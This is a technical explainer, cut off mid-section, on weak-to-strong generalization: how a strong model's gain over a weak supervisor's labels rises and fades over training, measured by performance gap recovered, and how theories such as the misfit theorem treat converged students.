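# Training Duration and the Rise and Fall of Weak-to-Strong Gains

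## Learning from a weaker model's labels, and what overfitting means there

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model trained on a less capable model's answers to become more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and measured the effect in language models from the GPT-4 family. When the two models differed greatly in size, the larger one's accuracy against the true answers often rose early in training and then fell as training continued. The measured gain therefore depends partly on how long the larger model has trained.

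Interest in the effect comes from a problem with human oversight. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs and training the model toward what the raters prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. If a model wrote a million lines of very complicated code, in an example from Burns and colleagues, no rater could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run. The human would then be a weak supervisor, and it would matter whether the model learned only what the human meant or also learned the human's mistakes.

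Nobody can easily run that experiment with people and superhuman models, so Burns and colleagues substituted a small model for the human and a larger model for the superhuman one. Researchers still use this setup for the same purpose, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains.

### The three-model experiment

The experiment needs three models and a task with known correct answers, called the ground truth. Each model has already learned from a large body of general text (pretraining) and then goes through a shorter round of training on the task itself (fine-tuning).

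The weak supervisor, or teacher, is a small model trained on ground truth. Its predictions on examples it hasn't seen are the weak labels. These can be hard labels ("yes") or probabilities ("yes, 0.7"). Burns and colleagues used probabilities for their 22 language classification tasks and hard labels for chess puzzles, where the label is the move the supervisor predicts.

The strong student is a larger model trained only on the weak labels. The strong ceiling is another copy of that model trained on ground-truth labels, to show what the student could have achieved with a perfect supervisor.

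The supervisor and the student have to learn from different examples, because a model's predictions on its own training data tend to be unusually good and would make the supervisor look better than it is. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related examples, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half. They trained the supervisor on one half and used it to label the other half for the student.

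Burns and colleagues argue that a strong student model can do better than its weak labels because fine-tuning does not have to teach it anything new. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked for. The weak labels only need to indicate which of its existing abilities the task calls for, and labels that are wrong fairly often may be good enough for that. But the training objective rewards the student equally for matching a weak label whether the label is right or wrong. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, described this tension in Bayesian terms. The data provide stronger evidence for the supervisor's crude rules than for the truth, while the student begins with a higher prior on the truth. One would therefore expect the prior to have more influence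 at first, and the evidence to have more as it accumulates.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which a weak model is an imperfect stand-in for a human supervisor. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because people wrote much of their training data, so they may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than present students imitate a small model's errors. Today's pretraining data also contain human-level answers to many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, which may make the right behavior artificially easy to bring out. Both differences could make the measured gains too optimistic.

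### Performance gap recovered

A student's raw accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how good its supervisor was and how good it could have been. Burns and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

All three scores are measured against ground truth on test examples outside the training data. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had trained on the true answers, and a PGR of 0 means it did only as well as its supervisor. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

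Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the strong ceiling answers 90%, leaving a gap of 30 points to recover. If the student peaks at 78% during training, its PGR at that point is (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 18/30 = 0.60. If its accuracy then falls to 73.5% by the end of training, its PGR falls to 13.5/30 = 0.45. This 15-point drop in PGR corresponds to a drop of only 4.5 points in accuracy.

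PGR points and accuracy points are worth distinguishing because the conversion between them varies with the pair of models. With a gap of 30 accuracy points, each PGR point equals 0.3 accuracy points. If the ceiling had been 70%, the same loss of 15 PGR points would have been 1.5 accuracy points, which may be within the noise on a small test set.

PGR is still the standard score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a half-billion-parameter model supervise a four-billion-parameter model on predicting which chat reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. The agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from the true answers. A person supervising a superhuman model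 would have no such server. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic production model, they found no statistically significant improvement.

### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

At each training step, the program takes a small batch of examples, computes how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels (the loss), and slightly adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. In their chess experiments, Burns and colleagues used 50,000 puzzles in batches of 32, or about 1,560 steps per epoch, and trained the student for five epochs. For reward modeling, where the student predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, they trained it for only one epoch.

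A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a particular step, so one run produces a series of students, each with its own PGR. In the invented case, 0.60 and 0.45 are the PGRs of two checkpoints from the same run.

Training has converged when further training can no longer lower the loss, and the model at that point is the converged solution. A few epochs of fine-tuning may not reach convergence. Early stopping means ending the run before convergence, or training to convergence and then going back to an earlier checkpoint.

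To decide which checkpoint to keep, researchers test the model on a held-out set, a group of examples left out of training. It matters whether those examples carry weak labels or true answers. EleutherAI divided its data into four parts: true answers for training the supervisor, weak labels for training the student, more weak labels for deciding when to stop the student, and true answers for the final test. Only the last part can show which checkpoint was best, but choosing by it, which is known as oracle early stopping, uses the information that the experiment is supposed to withhold. Oracle early stopping can therefore measure how much performance a student has lost, but it can't be used to prevent that loss when the true answers are unknown.

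### Two things that "overfitting" can mean

In most of machine learning, overfitting means that a model has memorized its training examples. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts earlier experiments in which standard neural networks memorized entire datasets with randomly assigned labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes how networks trained on data with some wrong labels first predict the true label even for many of the mislabeled examples, and only later memorize the wrong labels.

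The information a network stores this way is about particular examples. Storing the label "negative" for review 4,117 does not help the network classify review 4,118.

Overfitting to the weak supervisor differs from ordinary overfitting because the student learns mistakes that carry over to new examples. For example, a small model that judges film reviews might call every review with the word "not" in it negative. It would be right about "not worth the ticket" and wrong about "not a dull moment in it". A student can learn this rule from a few thousand reviews and repeat the mistake on new ones. Its predictions on new reviews then match the weak labels more often and the truth less often, so a test on held-out weak labels would show an improvement.

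Models usually memorize examples by seeing them repeatedly over several epochs, but they can learn a rule without seeing any example twice. During the first epoch every batch is new to the student, so if its agreement with the supervisor improves from one batch to the next, it must have learned something from earlier batches that applies to other inputs. Some of this is the task itself, and some may be the supervisor's systematic errors. Once the student has learned most of what it will learn about the task, mainly those errors remain to be learned, so its accuracy on the true answers can fall even during the first epoch. Burns and colleagues saw such falls on the reward modeling task, well before the end of its single epoch.

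### Why more data does not cure it

More data is the standard remedy for memorization, but whether it works here depends on the kind of error in the labels. A second invented example shows the difference.

Suppose a labeler answers yes-or-no questions and gets each one wrong independently with probability 0.4, so it is right 60% of the time. Because its errors have no pattern, the right answer is still the more common label among many similar questions. A student that learns the more common label will approach 100% accuracy as the data grow. Now suppose another labeler is also right 60% of the time, but is always right about some recognizable kinds of question and always wrong about the others. More labels from this one only make the wrong rule clearer, and a student that fits them closely ends at 60% accuracy.

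Weak supervisors mostly make errors that depend on the input, as Burns and colleagues note. Such errors are much harder to deal with than uniform random noise.

Write g(x) for the supervisor's prediction on an input x and f(x) for the student's. With unlimited data, training on squared error minimizes the average of (f(x) − g(x))² over all possible inputs. This average reaches its minimum, zero, only if f and g agree on essentially every input. The true labels don't appear in this expression. So if the student can express g and training reaches the minimum, the student becomes a copy of the supervisor. Their scores are then equal, which makes the numerator of the PGR, and so the PGR itself, zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has the same minimum when the labels are probabilities. The student in the first invented case, which had fallen from 78% to 73.5%, would keep falling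 until it reached 60%.

Something similar happens with real language models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce other models' predictions about the next word, including cases in which the student was larger than the teacher. The larger students predicted real text better than their teachers, but only when the amount of teacher-labeled text was limited. As the researchers increased that amount, within a range of 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the student's error rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. They give the same explanation as above, that a larger student can express the teacher's function and enough examples determine that function everywhere. They add that this explains only where the student ends up, not why it was better than the teacher along the way. When a run makes a single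 pass through its data, more data also means more training steps, so either could cause a decline in the student's performance.

### The finished student or a moment in training

The argument for a PGR of zero assumes unlimited data, a student that can represent the supervisor's function, and training to convergence. If any of these conditions is not met, the student may still outperform the supervisor, and theorists have found cases of this for each condition.

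Some explanations attribute the weak-to-strong gain to limits on what the student can represent. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarizes the view that a student inherits only those of its supervisor's errors that it can represent, and may filter out the rest however long it trains. The paper then extends this view to several supervisors. Other explanations attribute the gain to when training stops. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a very wide student that learns from unlimited teacher-labeled data. This student reproduces the teacher and gains nothing if it trains forever, but its error can be far smaller than the teacher's if training stops at the right time.

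Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear models in which the student has no more capacity than the teacher and always trains to convergence without any penalty. The student can still beat the teacher if the number of teacher-labeled examples falls in an intermediate range. Fewer examples give it too little to learn from, and more lead it to adopt the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) similarly finds that early stopping is not strictly necessary for a nonlinear student trained on a finite sample, although it is essential in an earlier analysis that trains on the whole population of inputs.

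The gain may persist after the student's training converges, or it may appear partway through and then fade. If it persists, a developer can train for as long as is convenient. If it fades, the developer has to choose when to stop without the true answers to check against.

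## What the training curves show

The training curves that Burns and colleagues published in 2023 are still the clearest evidence that a weak-to-strong gain can fade in real language models. Their models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute (the amount of calculation used in pretraining), so in the most uneven pairs the student had used about ten million times as much as its supervisor. They tested three kinds of task and trained for a different length on each.

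| Task | Epochs | Batch size | Early stopping | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | 2 | 32 | Yes, using held-out weak labels | Above 0.20 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.50 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | 32 | No | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 0.40 when the models are close in size |
| Reward modeling | 1 | 220 | No | About 0.10, almost never above 0.20 |

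The experiments on language tasks used weak-label early stopping, keeping the checkpoint that best matched the weak labels on held-out examples. The other two kept the final model. The amount of training in an epoch also varies. Five epochs of chess take about 7,800 steps. On the same data, an epoch in batches of 220 takes about a seventh as many steps as one in batches of 32.

### Reward modeling

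For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues plotted each student's accuracy on the true answers against how much of the epoch was complete. When the student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first, then started to drop well before the epoch ended. Repeated examples cannot explain this drop, because the student sees each example only once in the first epoch.

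Oracle early stopping typically raised PGR by about 5 points over the end of the run, which equals at most about 0.6 of an accuracy point. In the plots in the conference version by Burns and colleagues, the supervisors, students and ceilings for this task all lie between roughly 60% and 72% accuracy, so no pair has much more than 12 accuracy points to recover. But ordinary training recovered only about 10 PGR points on this task, so a student stopped at its peak would have about one and a half times the gain of a student trained to the end.

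The drop also seems to be separate from the generally poor results on this task. Burns and colleagues raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points by first training the student to predict the text of the same conversations, without the human ratings. They suspected that the base model did not represent the preference task clearly enough for weak labels to bring it out. Adding oracle early stopping to this extra training improved the results further, making them competitive with those on language tasks and chess. Early stopping would have added little if the extra training had already prevented the decline.

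### Language tasks

The language tasks show the same rise and fall over two epochs. Burns and colleagues published curves for eight of the 22 datasets, with the names masked, and summarized all 22 as median PGRs. The oracle checkpoint scored about 15 PGR points higher than the final model and about 10 points higher than the checkpoint chosen using weak labels.

By subtraction, early stopping on weak labels gained about 5 points. A student's agreement with held-out weak labels usually falls if it memorizes its training examples, but not if it learns the supervisor's habits. On this reading, about a third of the loss on language tasks looked like ordinary overfitting, and the other two thirds could not be detected from the weak labels. The split is approximate because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.

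The pooled medians probably also understate the loss for pairs with a large gap in size. For these pairs, oracle early stopping beat weak-label early stopping by about 15 points, compared with 10 for all pairs together. An added loss term that rewards the student's confidence in its own predictions reduced this difference to roughly 5 points. The large-gap pairs matter most because a human supervising a superhuman model would presumably resemble them more than the average pair.

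### Chess

The chess students trained for five epochs without early stopping, so they had the most opportunity to overfit. But Burns and colleagues plotted the chess results against student size, not training time, so the plots do not show whether accuracy peaked during a run.

For a given supervisor, PGR on chess went down as the student got larger. This may not be the same late decline seen in reward modeling, where accuracy fell when the gap between supervisor and student was large, because a student that never learned much from a poor supervisor would end up with the same low score as one that learned a lot and then lost it.

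Burns and colleagues did make one comparison over time. They could test each model on the chess puzzles before any fine-tuning, because the pretraining data included chess games written in the same notation. Some students with much weaker supervisors were less accurate after five epochs of training on weak labels than they had been before it. The comparison doesn't show whether their accuracy rose before it fell.

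### Comparing one task with another

The language results already include some early stopping, but the chess and reward modeling results include none, so a ranking of the three tasks by PGR partly reflects differences in how the models were trained.

The reported figures give a rough idea of how much this matters for two of the tasks. The language tasks would lose about 5 points without weak-label early stopping, and reward modeling would gain about 5 with oracle early stopping. Together these changes would narrow the difference between the two by about 10 points. But the largest students often recovered more than 50 points on language tasks, against about 10 in reward modeling, so most of the difference must come from something else. Burns and colleagues list its cause among their open questions. No similar correction is possible for chess without a training curve.

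Training length also varies within a smaller experiment on images. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two more capable vision models. They kept the students' internal features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. The less accurate student reached a PGR of 0.58 after 20 epochs, and the more accurate one reached 0.42 after five. Because training length differed, these results don't establish that a wider accuracy gap between supervisor and student is harder to recover.

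### Could noise produce the peak?

Oracle early stopping is biased upward because it picks the best of several measurements, which can't be lower than the last one. It therefore tends to show an improvement even if the student's true accuracy has stopped changing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that noisy evaluations may make their best accuracies slightly too high.

Suppose, for example, that a student's true accuracy stays at 65% while researchers evaluate 20 checkpoints, and each evaluation has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the best of the 20 results will be about 0.9 points too high. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 accuracy points, reporting the best result will overstate PGR by about 9 points.

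This is more than the 5 points reported for reward modeling. However, the example overstates the problem, because checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes on the same test questions, so the random error in the difference between two of them is much smaller than if they were independent. Still, the 5-point figure would be weak evidence by itself. Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the checkpoint on one half of the true labels and scoring it on the other half.

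Noise is unlikely to explain the whole effect. PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so random error should distort it most when the two models are similar. But Burns and colleagues found the declines in pairs that were far apart, while similar pairs mostly kept improving. The effect is also larger on language tasks. If the gap there is 20 accuracy points, 15 PGR points correspond to 3 points of accuracy, which is harder to attribute to chance.

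Six of the eight language datasets shown are among the eight on which Burns and colleagues tuned their training settings, using smaller models, so the published curves are not a random sample of the 22 datasets. Tuning for a good final score would be more likely to hide a late decline than to create one.

### Later experiments on open models

OpenAI released code for the experiment, and other researchers have since run it on models that anyone can download. They have mostly reported the student's final score. Few curves track an open language model's true accuracy through fine-tuning, and none of the open-model studies below includes one.

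EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B for three epochs on each of 25 datasets, then set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. They scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, instead of by accuracy. PGR was positive on all 21 remaining datasets, which is good evidence that the gain is not peculiar to OpenAI's models. But the results cover only the student checkpoints selected by early stopping on weak labels, so they don't show how much better an earlier checkpoint would have been or how much worse a later one would have been.

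*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) covers 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. The students also trained for three epochs here, long enough for the training and validation loss to level off. The study measures the student's gain from its accuracy before and after training. The gain could still have peaked earlier, because the student's accuracy on the true answers can change while the loss barely moves.

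The same experiment used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) shrinks over the run. This makes the effect of training time harder to measure. When a checkpoint is saved halfway through a three-epoch run, the learning rate is still fairly high, whereas a run planned to last half as long would have reduced it by then. The two models have seen the same number of examples but may not be equally accurate. To find out whether a student trained for too long, one would want both checkpoints and separate students trained for different lengths.

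*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stays close to the original recipe, using OpenAI's code and default settings. GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for two epochs. Each task has at most 20,000 examples, half of them for the student, so a run lasts no more than about 625 steps. The results are test accuracy and PGR for the trained student.

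At the smallest scale, the gain can be hard to detect. *Getting started with AI alignment research*, a guide on the forum LessWrong to reproducing the experiment, reports an accuracy of 65.0% for a GPT-2 supervisor and 65.5% for the larger GPT-2-medium student that learned from it. The ceiling was 69.9%, so the PGR was about 0.10. In the same run, a GPT-2-medium student taught by another GPT-2-medium finished at 68.9%, one point below its supervisor. That difference is twice the gain, and a late decline of the size seen in reward modeling would be undetectable at this precision.

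### Diagnosing overfitting from the final score

Some later papers describe students as overfitting but do not follow them through training. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained large models on smaller models' solutions to math problems. In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct supervised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Ordinary training gave a PGR of only 0.07. They then sampled ten answers per problem from the supervisor and kept only the problems on which its answers mostly agreed, which raised the PGR to 0.99. In a second stage, the improved student answered many of the discarded problems itself, which raised the PGR to 1.21. A PGR above 1 means that the student did better than the model trained on true answers.

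The results on a harder math benchmark and with DeepSeek models show the same pattern, so removing unreliable labels clearly helped. But a better final score after filtering does not show whether the original student had improved and then declined, or whether wrong labels had held it back from the first step. Going back to an earlier checkpoint could recover the lost accuracy only if the student had declined.

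The GSM8K figures are also less precise than they look. The gap between the Llama supervisor and the ceiling was only about 5.6 accuracy points, calculated from the accuracies and PGRs that Shi and colleagues report. The test set has 1,319 problems, so the initial PGR of 0.07 corresponds to about five more correct answers than the supervisor gave. The standard error of a single accuracy score is about 1.2 points, or more than 0.2 in PGR. The improvement from filtering is much larger than this error, but the difference between 0.07 and zero is not meaningful.

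### Curves with a different horizontal axis

Several other published curves resemble OpenAI's but measure something else. Wen and colleagues plot PGR against hours of work by their AI research agents. The line rises as the agents find better training methods, and it does not track one student through its training.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a student's ability to learn from a weak supervisor changes over pretraining. It tests hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers released copies from throughout pretraining. Early checkpoints failed to outperform the supervisor, but later ones succeeded after a fairly abrupt transition. So a student needs enough pretraining before it can benefit from weak labels. The result does not show how long fine-tuning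 should last.

Busbridge and colleagues' distillation experiments come closer, but the researchers varied the amount of teacher-labeled text from run to run, and the student models learned to predict the next word rather than to answer questions with known true labels.

The missing curves should be easy to produce. Each of these experiments needs true labels for its final test, so researchers could score intermediate checkpoints on the same questions. Fine-tuning the models Wen and colleagues chose takes less than two hours per run.

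### Curves from synthetic data

The later curves that track a student's true accuracy over training come from small artificial problems, where researchers know the correct rule exactly and can train as long as they like.

Yao and colleagues simulated a student learning one hidden direction in high-dimensional data. The supervisor's labels come from a direction that is partly right, and the student starts near the correct direction, which stands in for pretraining. The student beat its supervisor after a short training run (T = 30) but lost that advantage in a long one (T = 2,000). Their mathematical bound instead describes an early improvement followed by a plateau whose height depends on the supervisor's bias. The bound only limits how large the student's error can be, so the error may still fall and rise again below that limit.

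*From Linear to Nonlinear* studies a small two-layer student network trained on 75, 2,000 or 20,000 examples labeled by a simpler linear model. Accuracy peaked early and then declined only in the run with 20,000 examples. At that peak, the student made almost no errors on the true labels while still disagreeing with a noticeable share of the weak ones. When training continued until the student fit the weak labels completely, its test error rose back to about its supervisor's level. The curves for the two smaller datasets had no such peak, so even in a problem this simple, whether the student declines depends on how much data it has as well as how long it trains.

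## Why theories of fully trained students leave out time

Most early theories of weak-to-strong generalization describe a student that has finished training. In these theories, the student is the best available fit to the weak labels, and the goal is to determine when that fit is more accurate than the supervisor. This definition doesn't include the number of training steps, so it yields a single value for the gain, even though the gain measured in experiments changes during training.

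Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved the best-known result of this kind in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They showed that, under certain conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least its misfit, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, so the gain comes from the student's failure to match the supervisor's labels.

### The misfit theorem

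Charikar and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a fixed representation that turns each input into a list of features. Fine-tuning then learns a simple function of those features, usually just the last layer of the network. They compare this to learning Italian, which is easier for someone who knows Spanish and French because many of the useful features are already in place.

Write y(x) for the true answer on input x, g(x) for the supervisor's prediction and f(x) for the student's. Let D(a, b) be the average of (a(x) − b(x))² over all inputs. The theorem is

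D(f, y) ≤ D(g, y) − D(f, g)

The left side is the student's error. The right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- The loss is squared error, so the models predict numbers and not categories.
- The student chooses from a convex set of functions. If two functions are in the set, so is any mixture of their predictions, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other. All weighted sums of a fixed list of features form a convex set.
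- The set contains the true answer y.
- The student is the exact best fit to g within the set, averaged over every possible input. It therefore needs unlimited weak labels and training that runs to convergence.

The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, which may be any function at all, inside the student's set or outside it.

### Why the inequality holds

The proof takes a few lines. Write the supervisor's mistake g − y as (g − f) + (f − y), square it and average over inputs (E stands for the average):

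D(g, y) = D(f, g) + D(f, y) + 2E[(g − f)(f − y)]

This holds for any three functions. The theorem follows if the last term, the cross term, is never negative.

Suppose the student moves a small fraction λ of the way from f toward the truth, to f + λ(y − f). Because the set is convex and contains both f and y, it also contains this new function. But f was already the best fit to g, so the move can't bring the student any closer to g:

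D(f, g) − 2λE[(g − f)(y − f)] + λ²D(f, y) ≥ D(f, g)

If we subtract D(f, g) from both sides, divide by λ and let λ shrink to zero, we get E[(g − f)(y − f)] ≤ 0, which is the same as E[(g − f)(f − y)] ≥ 0.

The student is the projection of the supervisor onto the set, the nearest point in it. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If the set consists of all weighted sums of some features, the student could also move directly away from the truth, so the cross term must be zero and the gain equals the misfit.

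### An example with two directions

To illustrate the theorem, suppose inputs have two uncorrelated features, each with an average square of 1. A linear model is then a pair of weights, and D is the squared Euclidean distance between two models' weights.

The target is (1, 0), so the true answer depends only on the first feature. The supervisor is (0.8, 0.4), so it gives the first feature too little weight and also relies on the second, which is irrelevant. Its error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20.

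A student that can use only the first feature converges to (0.8, 0). Its error is 0.04, and its misfit of 0.16 equals its improvement over the supervisor. It still underweights the useful feature, as the supervisor does, because it can represent that mistake.

A student that can use both features converges to (0.8, 0.4), which is the supervisor. Its error is 0.20 and its misfit is 0, so it gains nothing. The theorem holds for both students, but the more flexible one has the higher error at the end of training.

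Before convergence, the inequality can fail. A student that starts at (0, 0) has an error of 1 and a misfit of 0.80. If the theorem applied, its error would be at most 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, which is impossible for a squared error. The identity with the cross term still holds, but the cross term contributes −1.6, and only convergence guarantees that it isn't negative. So a large misfit can mean that a fully trained student was unable to copy its supervisor, or that a partly trained one has hardly learned anything.

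### Misfit in experiments

Charikar and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data, where the student learned a linear function of 16 fixed features from 2,000 weakly labeled examples. They trained it for 1,000 epochs in batches of 32, or more than 60,000 steps. The gain was almost equal to the misfit. This was also true when they passed the output through a nonlinear function, a case the theorem doesn't cover because the set of functions is no longer convex.

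Their results on real molecules are less exact. The student was a linear layer on MolBERT, a model pretrained on chemical structures, and the supervisors were eight much smaller models. For predicting lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), the supervisor's error minus the misfit should have been an upper limit on the student's error, but all eight students exceeded it. For the best student, the limit was 0.90 and the actual error was 1.07. On a solubility dataset, four of the eight limits were negative.

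A second theorem in the paper allows for such discrepancies by adding error terms to the limit. It covers students that learn from a finite sample and cannot represent the truth perfectly. The terms that depend on the sample shrink only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as much data.

The misfit was still useful for ranking students. On two of the three molecular datasets, the student with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit was the best of the eight. But the same rule would work badly on checkpoints from one run. The supervisor's error is the same for all of them, so the rule would select the checkpoint that disagrees most with the supervisor, which is often the one with the least training.

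### Mistakes that neighboring examples contradict

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a different reason why a student might not copy its supervisor in classification. The supervisor can be as crude as a rule that calls a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". Suppose the rule mislabels a review, but many similar reviews, such as paraphrases, have correct labels. A student that treats similar reviews alike can copy the mistake only by getting those wrong too, which raises its training loss.

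Data has a property called expansion when sets of wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors. One theorem bounds the student's true error using the amount of expansion, the student's disagreement with the weak labels, and how often the student gives neighboring examples different answers.

The choice of student matters a great deal here, because a student that classifies reviews from word counts alone can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", match every weak label and learn nothing more. Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of sentences. They looked at reviews the rule could label and took the worst of five training runs. On truly negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. The student did not improve on the rule for truly positive reviews, where the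 rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%.

This theory doesn't include training time either. Its bound covers any classifier that fits the weak labels well enough and treats neighbors consistently enough, so it could be applied to a checkpoint saved before training has converged. If more training led the student to copy isolated mistakes, it would start to give neighboring reviews different answers, and the bound would become weaker. The theory doesn't determine whether or when that would happen.

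### Students that match every training label

In several other theories, the student matches its training labels perfectly. These theories usually study ridgeless regression, which is linear regression without a penalty on large weights. When a model has more features than training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels exactly. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, converges to the set with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm interpolator. The theories analyze only this limit of infinite training time, so training time is not a variable in them.

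A student like this can beat its supervisor even if it could represent the supervisor exactly. In the two-direction example, suppose the flexible student trains on one input, with feature values (2, 0.5). The supervisor's label is 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.8. The student converges to the smallest weights that produce this label, about (0.85, 0.21). It then has no training error, and its true error is about 0.07, compared with the supervisor's 0.20. A second input in a different direction would determine both weights, and the student would become a copy of the supervisor.

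The gain depends on which input the student is trained on. If the feature values had been (0.5, 2), the student would have put most of its weight on the useless feature and ended with an error of about 1.06. Minimum-norm students do well when the useful features in their representation vary more than the useless ones.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) studies a student whose representation makes the useful features stronger than they are in the teacher's. Benign overfitting means fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicting new cases well. The student could represent the teacher in full, but it is limited by the number of weak labels together with the preference for small weights. Depending on the number of labels, it either classifies new examples almost perfectly or does no better than guessing.

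*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue et al., 2025) gives an example in which one of the student's features carries the true answer and the many others are random noise. The supervisor sees only a corrupted version of the answer, and its error is 0.4. The student matches the supervisor's outputs almost perfectly on the training set, but its error on new inputs is only 0.16. It fits the supervisor's noise using the random features, which have different values on new inputs and so do little harm there. The remaining error arises because the supervisor tends to predict values that are too small, and the student learns this tendency. The example has a fixed end point and no training time, and the student's protection from the noise comes from its features.

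Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, find a similar protection when a student needs few features for the task. A strong model might identify a car's brand from the logo while a weak one relies on the overall design. The weak model's errors then depend on design details that have almost nothing to do with the logo, so they act like random label noise when the student is trained. The resulting error shrinks in proportion to d/N, where d is the number of dimensions the student needs and N is the number of weak labels. With 50 dimensions, going from 500 labels to 5,000 would reduce the ratio from 0.1 to 0.01. Errors in features that the two models share do not average out like this. The analysis describes the student after fitting and does not include the number of training steps.

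*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) asks when a student trained on a supervisor's labels can beat the same model trained on an equal number of true labels, which would mean a PGR above 1. In the paper's setting, this is possible only if the student has more features than examples. A minimum-norm student distorts what it learns, and a suitable supervisor can compensate, for example by leaving out features that the student would learn badly from so few examples. In experiments with real image classifiers, the students beat their supervisors but not the models trained on true labels. The amount of data is again what limits the student, which becomes identical to its supervisor when given unlimited weak labels.

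These theories of fully trained students seem to disagree about whether more weak labels help. More labels average away the noise for the student that looks at logos, but enough of them remove the gain for the student in ridgeless regression. Zeinalpour and Najafi, who also compare fully trained students, find both outcomes when the student has more random features than its supervisor. Whichever is scarcer, weak labels or student features, determines how much of the supervisor's error reaches the student. If labels are scarcer, adding too many eventually eliminates the gain, whereas if features are scarcer, extra labels only reduce estimation noise.

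### When fine-tuning changes the whole model

The misfit theorem applies best when training changes only a final layer on top of fixed features, as in the image experiment by Burns and colleagues. It applies much less well to full fine-tuning, where the features can change too. A neural network generally can't produce the average of the predictions of two other networks of the same size, so the set of possible students is no longer convex. The artificial experiments with a nonlinear output suggest that mild violations of convexity may not matter much, but they used fixed features and very small models.

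The student's capacity is a more serious problem. A large language model that can adjust all its parameters may well be able to reproduce a small model's habits. The larger students that Busbridge and colleagues trained reached their teachers' error once they had enough teacher-labeled text. For such a student, the misfit goes to zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the student will be no worse than its supervisor. That guarantee is compatible with a large temporary gain but gives no reason to expect one.

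The students in most language-model experiments also haven't reached the end point the theorem describes. In reward modeling, both the peak and the decline happened while the student was still changing, so a theory of the converged student cannot predict the peak's height or timing.

Charikar and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their theorem does not cover classification, and they suspect that extending it would require additional regularization terms in the training objective. They note that in Burns and colleagues' experiments, extra loss terms made students agree less with their supervisors and become more accurate.

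Finite data is a reasonable defense of the end-point view. Fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with the number of parameters in a large model, so even a converged student may not have seen enough weak labels to learn to imitate its supervisor on every input. That could explain why many students still have a positive PGR at the end of training, but not why an earlier checkpoint of the same student was better.

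### Treating a short run as a smaller class

Another defense is that a short training run restricts a student to functions near its starting point. One might then call those functions the student's class and apply the misfit theorem to them.

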